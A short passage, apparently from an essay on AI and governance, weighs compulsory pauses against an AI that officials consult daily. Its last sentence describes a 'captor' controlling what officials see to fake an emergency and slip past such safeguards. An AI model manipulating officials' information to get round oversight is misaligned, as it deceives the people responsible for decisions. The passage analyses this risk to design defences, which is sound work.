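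Delay gives people time to do that checking, but does little on its own against an AI that officials consult every day. A compulsory pause makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as changing how a country appoints its judges. In an emergency, waiting can do more damage than bad advice. A captor who controls what officials see may be able to convince them that they face an emergency.
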